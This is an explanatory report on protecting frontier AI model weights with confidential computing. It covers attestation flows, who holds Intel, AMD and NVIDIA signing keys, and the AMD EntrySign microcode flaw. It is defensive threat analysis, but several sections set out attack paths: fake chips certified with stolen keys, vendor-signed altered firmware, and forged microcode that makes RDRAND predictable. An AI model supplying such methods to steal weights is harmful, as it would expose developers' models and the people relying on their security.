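# Trust in chip vendors' firmware and attestation root keys when protecting frontier AI model weights

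## How attestation makes an AI developer rely on its chip vendors

Confidential computing protects data while a computer works on it. Encryption already protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor must hold data unencrypted to compute with it, and on an ordinary server the machine's administrators can read that data. Confidential computing moves the work into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's administrators and operating system.

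An AI developer can use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to run its model in a data centre whose staff it does not trust. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model, so the developer stores them encrypted and releases the decryption key only to a machine that presents a signed report of its hardware and software. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design the chips that produce these reports, write the chips' lowest-level code (the firmware), and hold the signing keys that make the reports credible. The developer therefore depends less on the data centre's administrators and more on these chip vendors.

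### Where the weights become readable

For now, a machine must decrypt a frontier model's weights in full to run the model. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this, but according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, it is not yet usable at the speed and scale of models with hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. The decrypted weights are exposed to anyone else who can read that machine's memory.

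Rented servers normally run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines and can read all of their memory. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, which shuts the hypervisor out. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version works. A small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, the AMD Secure Processor, uses a hardware random number generator to create a memory encryption key for each virtual machine, so even two virtual machines started from identical files get different keys. The Secure Processor sends each key to the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot reach, and the controller encrypts everything before it goes to the memory chips.

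Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied how NVIDIA does this on its H100 GPU. Like the main processor, the GPU cannot compute on ciphertext, so the weights are in plaintext in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the host from reading that memory and encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the confidential virtual machine. On servers with several of NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs, it also encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

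### Measurements and attestation reports

The protection helps a remote developer only if the developer can tell that it is switched on. A dishonest operator could run the developer's software on an ordinary server and claim that it was protected. The developer can check using a procedure called attestation.

It starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code that the machine loads. A hash function turns any input into a short fixed-length value, and changing a single byte of the input changes the value. AMD's Secure Processor builds the measurement one page of memory at a time while the virtual machine loads:

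new value = SHA-384(old value, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each step includes the previous value, so the final measurement depends on the contents of every measured page, where each page was placed and the order in which they were added. In a typical set-up, the measurement covers the virtual machine's own firmware, its Linux kernel, its initial file system and the starting state of the processor. It does not cover programs that the machine downloads later. A matching measurement shows that the measured code is the code the developer expected, but that code could still be unsafe.

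The chip then puts the measurement into an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. AMD's report also contains the chip's firmware version numbers, security settings (such as whether debugging is off) and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The chip signs the report with an attestation key unique to that chip. On AMD's processors, the chip derives the key from a secret burned into the silicon at manufacture and the current firmware versions.

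A signature is of little use unless the person checking it knows whose key made it. The vendor therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given attestation key belongs to a genuine chip. The vendor signs that certificate with another key, which has its own certificate, and so on up to the attestation root key, from which all the vendor's attestation certificates descend.

### A server requests the model key

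NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence for a server with a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor and one NVIDIA GPU. It begins well before the server starts, when the developer builds the virtual machine's image, encrypts the weights, and gives the decryption key to a key-release service along with a policy stating which machines may receive it. The data centre's operator then launches the image and assigns the GPU to it.

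The service sends the new virtual machine a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Software inside the virtual machine collects one report from the processor and one from the GPU, both tied to that nonce, and sends them back. The virtual machine also generates a key pair for an encrypted connection and places a hash of the public key in the free 64 bytes of the processor's report. The hash lets the service confirm that the connection ends inside the machine that produced the report, not at a relay in between. The service then makes the following checks.

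| Check | What the service compares | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The nonce in the reports with the one it sent | The service itself |
| Signature | Each report with the attestation key that should have signed it | The chip that holds the key |
| Certificate chain | Each attestation key's certificate, link by link, up to the attestation root key | AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU |
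| Revocation | The certificates with the vendor's record of withdrawn ones | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Firmware version | The processor's version numbers with the developer's minimum | AMD for the numbers, the developer for the minimum |
| Reference values | Hashes of the GPU's firmware and driver with a signed list of correct ones | NVIDIA |
| Software measurement | The hash of the virtual machine's starting contents with the expected hash | The developer for the expected hash, AMD's firmware for the hash found |

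If everything matches and the service has confirmed the requester's identity, it sends the key over the encrypted connection. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, loads them onto the GPU and starts answering requests.

The developer has most control over the last row of the table, because it can calculate the expected measurement in advance. If its build process is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always yields the same bytes, anyone with the source can repeat the calculation. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) uses this method so that users need not trust whoever distributed a virtual machine image. With this method, the developer knows which hash to expect, but it still has to trust the vendor about which hash the chip measured.

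The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published a general model of attestation as *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) applies it to confidential virtual machines. In this model, an endorser vouches for the device, a reference value provider supplies the correct measurements, and a verifier compares the evidence with both. A different organisation can fill each role. NVIDIA states in *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* that it fills two of them for its networking products, and the table shows the same arrangement for its GPUs.

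A vendor may also be the verifier. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's quote itself and forwards the GPU's report to a checking service at NVIDIA (Intel, 2026). A customer can replace the forwarding with a local verifier, but that verifier still fetches reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. Running a local verifier means NVIDIA's servers don't have to be up at the moment of the request, but it does little to reduce the customer's reliance on NVIDIA's information being correct.

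### Certifying a false chip

Only a certificate distinguishes a genuine chip's attestation key from a key generated on a laptop. Anyone who could use AMD's attestation root key could certify their own key and sign reports with it. Those reports could list an up-to-date firmware version and the measurement the developer expects, even if no TEE produced them. They would pass every check in the table, including the revocation check, because AMD would not know there was anything to revoke. If the impostor could also get past the identity check, the service would send the model key to an unprotected machine.

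The same risk applies to GPUs. Someone who controls the host and has NVIDIA's root key could attach a false GPU to a genuine confidential virtual machine, which would then send it the weights. Having two vendors in one server does not provide a backup, because each vouches for a different part, and a false certificate from either may be enough to expose the weights.

An attacker who steals the root key cannot use it to decrypt a machine that is already running, because it is a signing key and nothing in the running machine uses it for encryption. The memory key of each confidential virtual machine is a fresh random number, so nobody can calculate it from the root key. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on their own session keys when the GPU starts. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that they negotiate one shared secret and derive from it separate keys for the different channels and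 directions of traffic. The connection to the key-release service uses a key pair that the virtual machine made for itself.

This protects the machine but not necessarily the model weights on it. If the developer uses one decryption key for all copies of a model, a fake chip that obtains the key can decrypt any encrypted copy its owner has acquired, exposing the same weights that the untouched server is running.

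### Signing altered firmware

The firmware signing key lets its holder approve code for the chip to run. A chip loads firmware or microcode (updatable code inside a processor that defines how it carries out some instructions) only with a valid signature from its vendor. This stops a hostile data-centre operator from installing its own code, but a genuine chip will also load harmful code if the vendor has signed it, because the signature shows only who approved the code.

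This firmware enforces the isolation. Intel's case is the easiest to follow because engineers discuss it openly on the Linux mailing lists. Intel's TDX module protects the memory and processor state of confidential virtual machines from the host. Gao notes in *Runtime TDX module update support* that the module is software and needs updates. In May 2026 he posted the code for one step of a live update in *x86/virt/tdx: Restore TDX module state* (Gao, 2026). The old module saves its state and shuts down, then the new one restores that state and takes over the virtual machines, which keep running throughout. This spares operators from having to empty the server first. However, it also means that an altered module with Intel's signature could take over virtual machines that passed attestation weeks ago and have held decrypted weights ever since. The key-release service would not be involved,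 because it would already have released the keys.

Altered firmware could also deceive the service about new requests. On AMD's processors, the Secure Processor's firmware calculates the measurement and assembles the report, so an altered version could report the expected hash for a virtual machine that does not have it. The service's firmware check would probably not catch this, because the report identifies that firmware by a version number, which the signer assigns. NVIDIA's reports are somewhat harder to fake. They contain hashes of the GPU's firmware, and altered firmware would ordinarily produce hashes that are missing from NVIDIA's list of reference values, which has its own certificate chain. An insider would also need to get a list with the new hashes signed, or else alter code that runs before the hashing starts.

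An attack with altered firmware, unlike certifying a false chip, requires somebody to install the firmware on the target machine. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the data-centre operator controls firmware updates, so an outsider with a stolen firmware signing key would need the operator's help or a way into the operator's systems. That makes the attack harder, but confidential computing assumes that the host may be hostile, and a developer who accepts that assumption cannot count on the host to keep bad firmware out.

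Developers cannot reasonably ask vendors to give up the power to update their chips, because researchers keep finding flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP, and the fix usually arrives as new firmware or microcode. A chip that accepted no updates would be safe from malicious ones but would keep every flaw it shipped with. Outside inspection might offset some of the risk of malicious updates, but most of the relevant code is closed. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from the host with confidential mode on, and 1,042 locations still returned data. They could find no public documentation of what each register does.

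### Where the developer's personnel controls stop

A developer can guard against insiders by vetting the people it hires, requiring two of them to approve any sensitive action, and keeping logs that a third person reads. In the worked example, it needs these measures for the staff who build the virtual machine image, edit the release policy and administer the key-release service. NVIDIA states that confidential computing does not protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator.

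The people who can use an attestation root key or a firmware signing key work for the chip vendor, on its premises and systems. The AI developer does not choose them, cannot add its own employee as a second approver, and does not receive their logs. Vendors have their own controls, which may well be stricter than the developer's. AMD, for example, keeps its root key in dedicated hardware modules. But attestation reports contain no evidence of these controls, so the developer has to trust the vendor to maintain them.

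The attack would also not trigger the developer's own controls. Two-person approval guards against changes to the release policy, but a fake chip with a valid certificate satisfies the existing policy. The service would release the key automatically and log the release as it does for any approved server. Altered firmware on a running server would not create a log entry at all, because it makes no request for the key.

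Asad and colleagues contrast confidential computing with cloud companies' background checks and access audits, which they call administrative rather than cryptographic. The contrast is fair for the cloud company, but the cryptography itself depends on administrative controls at Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which choose and supervise the people with access to their keys. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that an SEV-SNP deployment "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". For most customers that is probably a good trade, since a chip vendor has more to lose from a scandal than a night-shift technician does, and far fewer people need watching. But NVIDIA's own table of who must trust whom leaves out the chip maker, though its seven rows run from the model provider to the end user.

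## Who holds the keys and writes the firmware at Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each run their own hierarchy of signing keys. The attestation root key at the top needs to sign only a handful of certificates, and one or more intermediate keys below it do the everyday signing. This lets a vendor keep its root key offline, but it also gives a thief more targets. Anyone who can use an intermediate key can certify a fake chip, and its certificate will chain to the genuine root.

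The vendors differ most in how each chip gets its key and in what the vendor keeps after the chip leaves the factory. NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of each GPU's private key. Intel reportedly keeps a copy of the secret that identifies each processor. AMD must also keep some record of its chips' keys, because it issues new certificates for processors it has already sold.

### Intel

Intel first built its attestation system for Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects a small part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX uses the same system. Intel supports this form of attestation on every product with TDX, but on only some of those with SGX. The chain runs as follows:

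Intel SGX root key → intermediate key → provisioning certification key → attestation key → quote

Each provisioning certification key (PCK) belongs to one server, and Intel issues a certificate for it. Intel also supplies a small program called the quoting enclave, which runs on the server and generates an attestation key. A second Intel enclave certifies that key by signing it with the PCK. When a confidential virtual machine needs a quote, the quoting enclave checks the processor's description of the machine and signs it with the attestation key, not the PCK.

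Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that a developer can periodically download Intel's certificates and store them, so Intel's servers no longer have to be reachable for every check, as they did under Intel's older scheme.

The PCK ultimately comes from a secret in the processor's fuses. Each processor has two such secrets, the Root Seal Key and the Root Provisioning Key, and Intel treats them in opposite ways.

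The processor uses the Root Seal Key to encrypt data that only the same processor should be able to read later. Intel says it generates each key at random, burns it into the processor's fuses and then removes all traces of it from its systems. Intel published this statement for customers who could not validate how the key stays private from Intel, but the statement includes no evidence that they could check.

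The Root Provisioning Key identifies a processor to Intel. *Key Derivation*, a page in a third-party guide to confidential computing, describes how Intel creates and uses it. Intel generates the key at an offline facility in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it. Intel burns the key into the processor and stores a copy in a secure database. When a processor applies for a certificate, its request includes keys derived from the Root Provisioning Key. Intel derives the same keys from its copy, and a match shows that the request came from an Intel processor.

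Servers with several processors go through a related procedure. Intel's registration service checks that the server is genuine, stores its provisioning root keys and later uses them to calculate the public half of each PCK for the certificate. A public key of this kind is normally calculated from the private one, so someone who could read the stored keys and knew the derivation could probably calculate the private PCKs too. They could then produce quotes in the name of a genuine server without using the root key, and the server's certificate would be one that Intel had issued correctly. Intel's erasure of the Root Seal Key does not reduce this risk, because Intel recognises a processor by its Root Provisioning Key.

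An attacker could also try to take keys from the processor itself. In March 2026, a researcher claimed to have extracted one from Intel's Gemini Lake platform. Intel (2026) replied that he had relied on flaws it had already mitigated.

Intel also decides which firmware counts as up to date. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes the procedure for updating the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the protection to hold. When part of it needs a security update, Intel adds the new signed version, operators install it, and developers use attestation to check that it is installed. Intel issues PCK certificates for particular version levels, so an updated server needs a different certificate. Intel signs its list of accepted versions with a key that also chains to the SGX root key. Anyone who controlled that root key could both certify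 a false server and declare flawed firmware up to date.

A developer who uses TDX has to trust Intel-signed code: the processor's microcode, the loader that installs the TDX module, the TDX module itself and the two enclaves that handle the attestation keys. Intel publishes source code for much of its attestation software, including the library that verifies quotes, but keeps its microcode closed. Outsiders can check the published source for mistakes, but without a reproducible build, the developer has to trust Intel that the compiled version on a particular server matches it.

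Intel has announced that Diamond Rapids, a coming generation of its Xeon server processors, will be the last to support SGX. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel cited no security reason and said it expects future demand to favour TDX, which does not require extensive changes to the programs it protects. It also plans to add protected device connections, post-quantum cryptography and better attestation to TDX, but has given no dates.

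The decision affects key custody because an SGX enclave currently signs TDX quotes. Later processors will presumably need something else to sign them. Developers would then have to trust new Intel code, and possibly a new certificate chain.

### AMD

AMD root key (ARK) → AMD SEV key (ASK) → chip key (VCEK) → attestation report

AMD assigns a separate attestation root key, called the AMD Root Key (ARK), to each product, such as the Milan generation of its EPYC server processors, according to its *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023). Stealing one ARK would therefore expose only one product, unless the thief could reach the others in the same place.

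Asad and colleagues say that AMD keeps the ARK in HSMs and uses it only to sign an intermediate key for each processor family. Their primer comes from the company Confidential.ai, not from AMD. Even if they are right, an HSM only prevents the key from being copied. It still signs whatever an authorised user submits, so the ARK's security also depends on who has that authority and whether one person can use it alone.

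The intermediate key, the ASK, signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key, which AMD calls the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). A firmware update changes the VCEK, so the chip needs a new certificate. AMD supplies these certificates through its Key Distribution Service (KDS), which the IETF describes as a single global service on the public internet. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a verifier sends the chip's identifier and firmware versions, and the service returns the matching certificate. The service also supplies the ARK and ASK certificates and the list of revoked certificates.

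Developers should not download the ARK certificate for each check, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false root. Asad and colleagues recommend building a known copy into the verifier instead. This does not protect against misuse of the real key.

The distribution service can certify a key that the chip did not have when it left the factory. The request does not include the chip's public key, so AMD must have another way to find it. AMD may have kept the chip's secret, or a value derived from it, or it may have calculated public keys in advance for firmware versions that did not yet exist. If it kept a secret, it has a database to guard, much as Intel does. Asad and colleagues write that no software can read the secret in the chip's fuses, though researchers have since defeated this protection on Milan. Their statement does not cover what AMD keeps in its own records.

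AMD offers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) to cloud providers that do not want each report to reveal which physical chip produced it. According to the confidential-computing company enclaive, this key comes from a seed that AMD's service maintains, with dedicated seeds for each enrolled provider. The provider requests certificates and key material from AMD and loads the material onto its servers. A separate intermediate key, the ASVK, signs the VLEK certificates.

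The VCEK and the VLEK carry different risks if AMD is breached, although Asad and colleagues consider them equivalent for someone checking a report, apart from whether the chip can be identified. AMD holds the VLEK seeds by design, and a thief who copied one might be able to sign reports in the name of a cloud provider without having any of its processors. A VLEK certificate also contains no chip identifier, so the developer cannot use it to restrict key release to a list of known chips. The report shows which type of key signed it, so a developer who wants to avoid these risks can configure the key-release service to refuse reports signed with a VLEK.

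Most of the firmware that a developer must trust runs on AMD's Secure Processor, an Arm core that starts before the main processor. Boot code fixed in the chip loads a bootloader, an operating system and the SEV-SNP firmware, which manages confidential virtual machines. The rest is microcode, which runs on the main processor's cores. On the Milan and Genoa generations, the attestation report gives version numbers for the bootloader, the operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode, and newer generations add a fifth component. A flaw in any of these components could undermine the report, so a developer who sets a minimum version has to set one for each.

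### NVIDIA

NVIDIA root key → model key → provisioner key → GPU identity key → attestation key → attestation report

Gu and colleagues found that the H100 GPU supplies the certificates for its identity key and attestation key, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the rest of the certificate chain. Because an attacker might have altered the driver, the verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own.

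NVIDIA burns a unique private identity key into the fuses of each H100. According to the company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA keeps the matching public key but destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. This implies that copies exist outside the GPU for a time, so the key's secrecy depends on how the factory handles them before destroying them. Nobody can confirm the destruction afterwards by examining the GPU.

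NVIDIA's design gives it no need to keep copies of the GPUs' private keys. At each full reset, the GPU combines its fuse secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, then signs a certificate for that key with its own identity key. New firmware leads to a new attestation key, as on AMD's processors, but NVIDIA does not have to certify it because the GPU does. If NVIDIA does destroy its copies of the private keys, someone who broke into its records would find only public keys. That person could not impersonate an existing GPU, and would need one of NVIDIA's certificate-signing keys to certify a fake one.

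#### Signing keys at the factory

NVIDIA's clearest account of where it keeps certificate-signing keys covers a different product, a tray of network switches. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026), an internal service called ISS ORCA holds the root key, and an intermediate key is kept at NVIDIA's headquarters. Below them, the manufacturing facilities have their own provisioning authorities, which sign each device's certificate. The *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four such authorities for the switch trays in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems. They are numbered as high as 17, so there may be others.

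The provisioner key in the H100's chain has the same job as these authorities, since it signs the certificate for each GPU's identity key. The switch-tray document does not establish that factories also hold GPU provisioner keys, though this is plausible. NVIDIA publishes device and platform certificates separately, and its rules for one may not apply to the other.

If GPUs follow the same pattern, a factory's signing key would be a much easier target than the root key. The factory has to certify devices at the speed of the production line, so machines on site can probably use the key all day. More people can get near such a key than near one at headquarters, and an attacker could use it to certify a fake device. Separate authorities limit the damage, because NVIDIA can revoke one without revoking the rest. But revoking one would also make every genuine device it had certified fail attestation,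 so NVIDIA and its customers have a reason to hesitate.

Customers cannot replace NVIDIA's certificates with their own on at least some of these products. For the external root-of-trust chips in NVIDIA's network equipment, every attestation certificate must descend from an NVIDIA root, according to *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026). Outsiders can report a compromise through a page on the company's public certificate site, which also has a section for certificate policies (NVIDIA).

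#### NVIDIA's attestation services

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies reference values, the OCSP service reports whether a certificate has been revoked, and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) checks a GPU's report on the customer's behalf.

An H100's report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the GPU's driver and start-up firmware. Gu and colleagues describe how a verifier uses these identifiers to fetch the matching files of reference values, called RIM files. Each file is signed and has a certificate chain that ends in a different root certificate from the one for GPU identities. NVIDIA uses a comparable three-level chain for its network devices, in which a root authority certifies an authority for each product, which certifies the key that signs the reference values. Because the GPU's identity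 and reference-value roots are separate, a thief with NVIDIA's identity root key, unlike one with Intel's SGX root key, could not also sign false reference values. But the thief might not need to, because a false GPU could report the correct values from NVIDIA's published files.

A customer who uses NRAS leaves the whole check of the GPU's report to NVIDIA. Nertney said in 2023 that the service makes the same checks a key-release service would otherwise make, then applies a policy that can allow for mismatches NVIDIA already knows about. It returns the result in a signed token. The customer verifies the token with a public key that NRAS also provides, then applies its own policy.

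A customer who relies on a token from NRAS also has to trust the key that signs it. Someone who could sign tokens as NRAS could approve an unprotected machine without any chip key, identity certificate or false reference value. NVIDIA limits the use of a stolen signing key by making its certificate expire after 24 hours, but the system that issues those certificates remains a target for as long as it runs. A customer can avoid this risk by running a local verifier, which checks the GPU's report directly and doesn't need a token.

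The policy step also gives NVIDIA some discretion. NVIDIA may have good reasons to accept a known mismatch, such as a harmless difference between firmware builds, but a developer protecting valuable weights may want to make that decision itself. Besides an overall pass or fail, NRAS returns detailed results, including the expiry date and revocation status of the certificates behind the reference values (NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*). The developer can use these results to apply a stricter policy than NVIDIA's.

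#### The GPU's firmware

NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware and microcode that runs on the H100. Gu and colleagues pieced together the boot sequence from NVIDIA's open-source driver, its patents and a post by one of its engineers. On boards that have one, a separate Microchip security microcontroller checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, and that processor's own permanent boot code checks it too. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the first code for the GPU System Processor, which handles initialisation and resource management. That code checks the larger resource-management program before that program starts. Another unit, SEC2, protects data transfers and erases memory between customers.

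The sources disagree about which unit produces the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents assign the task to SEC2, while a conference talk by its engineers assigned it to the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues could not settle the question because the firmware on both is closed. They point out that the answer makes no difference to security in principle, since the developer has to trust both units. Their inability to settle it still shows how little an outsider can confirm. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, relies on speculation, labelled as such, for components that its experiments could not reach.

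Nertney writes that NVIDIA has encrypted firmware since its T4 GPU to make it harder for attackers to search for vulnerabilities. Encryption also hinders independent researchers, so customers depend more on NVIDIA's own review.

### Custody of each key

Most published custody statements concern the root keys or the secrets inside chips. Much less is published about the intermediate keys and the firmware signing keys, even though staff and automated systems have to use them regularly. In the table, "none found" means that no statement about custody was found in the vendor's public attestation documents. The vendor may still have a rule.

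| Key or secret | Holder | Published custody statement | Undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX root key | Intel | None found | Where Intel keeps it and who can use it |
| Intel Root Provisioning Key | The processor and Intel | Made in an HSM at an offline facility, with copies in secure databases (third-party account) | Who can read the databases |
| Intel Root Seal Key | The processor only, according to Intel | Intel erases every trace after manufacture | Whether anyone outside Intel has checked |
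| AMD root keys (ARK), one per product | AMD | In HSMs, used only to sign the ASK (third-party account) | Who can authorise a signature |
| AMD intermediate keys (ASK and ASVK) | AMD | None found | Whether automated systems can use them |
| Secret behind AMD's VCEK | The processor, and possibly AMD | No software can read it from the chip (third-party account) | What AMD keeps in order to issue later certificates |
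| Seeds for AMD's VLEK | AMD | Separate seeds for each cloud provider (third-party account) | Who at AMD can read them |
| NVIDIA H100 identity key | The GPU only, according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA destroys all copies during manufacture | Whether anyone outside NVIDIA has checked |
| NVIDIA root, model and provisioner keys for GPUs | NVIDIA | None found | Whether factories hold provisioner keys |
| NVIDIA signing keys for switch trays | NVIDIA and its manufacturing facilities | Root with an internal service, one intermediate at headquarters, others for the factories | What protects the factory keys |
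| NVIDIA reference-value signing keys | NVIDIA | None found | Who can approve a new set of values |
| NRAS token keys | NVIDIA | Certificates last 24 hours (2023) | Who controls the system that issues them |
| Firmware signing keys | Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, each for its own chips | None found | Where they are, and how many people must approve a release |

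## AMD's microcode check that accepted forged updates

A well-guarded firmware signing key offers no protection if the chip also accepts updates that weren't signed with it. In September 2024, five security researchers at Google told AMD that its processors had this flaw, which they named EntrySign. The processors checked new microcode with the wrong kind of cryptographic function, so without stealing AMD's private key, anyone who knew one particular value could produce updates that passed. That value was printed as an example in a public standard.

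To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, according to Google's advisory as reproduced by Solar Designer (2025) in the public security mailing list thread *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. Someone with those rights can already read everything on an ordinary server, so the flaw adds little there. It matters more when the server uses SEV-SNP, which is supposed to protect virtual machines from such an attacker.

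### How the chip recognised an AMD update

To sign a long file, a vendor normally reduces it to a short hash and signs the hash with its private key. The chip recalculates the hash and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature against it. This works only if nobody can find a second file with the same hash (a collision), because the signature would be valid for that file too.

AMD's processors checked AMD's public key by its hash and checked the signature against a hash of the update. AMD used a function called AES-CMAC for both hashes, according to the Google team's technical write-up, which Solar Designer quotes.

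AES-CMAC is a message authentication code. Two parties who share a secret key use it to attach a short tag to each message, so that the receiver can detect tampering. The calculation goes through the message in blocks of 16 bytes:

new value = AES(key, old value XOR next block)

AES is a standard cipher, XOR combines two values bit by bit, and the last value is the tag. (The final block gets one extra step, which makes no difference here.) Someone without the key cannot predict any of these values, and so cannot construct a second message with the same tag. But anyone who has the key can calculate them all, change most of the message, and work out a block that cancels the effect of the changes on the tag. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 has no key, so anyone can calculate it and see every intermediate value, but nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same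 output.

AMD's check was therefore safe only while the CMAC key stayed secret, but AMD had put that key in every processor it sold because each chip needs it to run the check. An attacker who extracted the key from one chip could forge updates for every other chip with the same key. Google's team suggested several ways to extract it, including photographing the chip's permanent memory with an electron microscope and measuring the chip's power consumption during the check. They thought it safe to assume that such a key would eventually become known.

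The team obtained the key from an old Zen 1 processor (AMD has called its core designs Zen since 2017). They noticed that it matched the example key in the appendix of the US government standard for CMAC. AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. With the key, the researchers defeated both steps of the check. They created public keys with the same hash as AMD's, so the chip would accept them as AMD's own. They also created an update that matched a signature AMD had issued for something else.

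### The key or the function

The example key attracted the most ridicule, but participants in the mailing-list thread disagreed about whether it was the real mistake. Solar Designer instead blamed the use of CMAC "without understanding its properties". He argued that AMD's engineers apparently hadn't realised the key had to be secret, and that a standard, tested value was a sensible choice given that misunderstanding. He added that Google's team seemed to have had the key before recognising it, so any other fixed key would have led to the same result. HMAC, another message authentication code, is built from a hash function and would have stayed as strong as that function even with a published key, so he could see how someone might have expected the same of CMAC.

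Bachmeyer (2025) was less forgiving, arguing that any key other than a public key must be secret and that using an example value is like choosing "password" as a password. He added that if HMAC is safe with a known key, AMD might as well have used a plain hash. Campbell (2025) replied that HMAC with a known key does block one kind of attack on plain hashes, in which someone who knows the hash of a secret message calculates the hash of a longer one. That attack is not relevant to signatures, so he called using HMAC with a fixed key for them "extra silly", though not harmful to security. He called CMAC "abjectly unfit for signatures".

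Solar Designer and Campbell are right about the cause. If AMD had used a random key, an attacker would have needed to extract it only once, and the check would then have failed in the same way. But AMD made the damage worse by using one key for several generations, since a new key for each would have forced the attacker to start again each time. The example key also suggests a weakness in AMD's internal review, because a cryptographer who read the code would have had a fair chance of recognising the key or questioning the function, yet both remained from Zen 1 to Zen 4. AI developers who relied on SEV-SNP in those years could not have reviewed the code themselves, because AMD did not publish it.

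### What forged microcode could do

Microcode runs below the operating system and hypervisor, on the same cores that process decrypted data. The abstract for one of the team's talks, listed as Thinkst's *EntrySign*, describes this level as having maximum control over the core and its internal buffers. A forged update could change what ordinary instructions do inside a confidential virtual machine, including instructions that handle model weights. AMD acknowledged in its security bulletin that the flaw could lead to a loss of confidentiality and integrity for an SEV-SNP virtual machine, and rated its severity 7.2 out of 10.

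Google's team published a demonstration update that was deliberately harmless. It made RDRAND, the instruction that supplies random numbers, always return 4, but marked each result as invalid so that correctly written software would reject it. An attacker could mark the results as valid instead. A virtual machine that relied on RDRAND alone would then generate predictable keys, possibly including the key for its connection to the key-release service.

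EntrySign made it possible to forge microcode updates without AMD's firmware signing key, and a data-centre operator can already load microcode. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how operators can update microcode after a system has finished starting up, so a dishonest operator could probably wait to load a forged update until the virtual machine had received the model key. Until AMD released its fix, the attestation report would have looked normal. A genuine chip would have signed it with a genuine key from AMD's certificate chain, and the measurement would have been correct because the virtual machine's own software was unchanged.

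### Fixes and dates

Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD released fixes to computer manufacturers in mid-December. In January 2025, before the flaw was announced, the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a download page. Tavis Ormandy, one of the five researchers, pointed this out publicly and complained that it was the first time he had been allowed to see the patch. Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February, but Google held back the technical details and its tools until 5 March.

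During those months, an AI developer could not have protected itself by demanding the fixed version, because it had no way of knowing that one was needed. In *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* (Culafi, 2025), a Google spokesperson defended the private handling as necessary to preserve the integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines. That is reasonable, since an early announcement would also have told hostile operators. But Google also runs a large cloud business, and private handling means that server operators may learn of such a flaw before the people whose data is on their servers.

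AMD's first bulletin listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. AMD added Zen 5, its newest generation of server processors, nine weeks later, on 7 April 2025. The list then included every generation that supports SEV-SNP.

| Server processors | Fix released to manufacturers | What a remote verifier should require |
|---|---|---|
| Naples (Zen 1) | 13 December 2024 | Not applicable, no SEV-SNP |
| Rome (Zen 2) | 13 December 2024 | Not applicable, no SEV-SNP |
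| Milan (Zen 3) | 13 December 2024 | SNP firmware number of at least 24 |
| Genoa (Zen 4) | 16 December 2024 | SNP firmware number of at least 23 |
| Turin (Zen 5) | Planned for April 2025 | SEV firmware 1.55.59 or later |

The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates the AMD Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores, so that the new check is in place before they can load any microcode. Otherwise, an attacker could load a forged update while the old check was still active.

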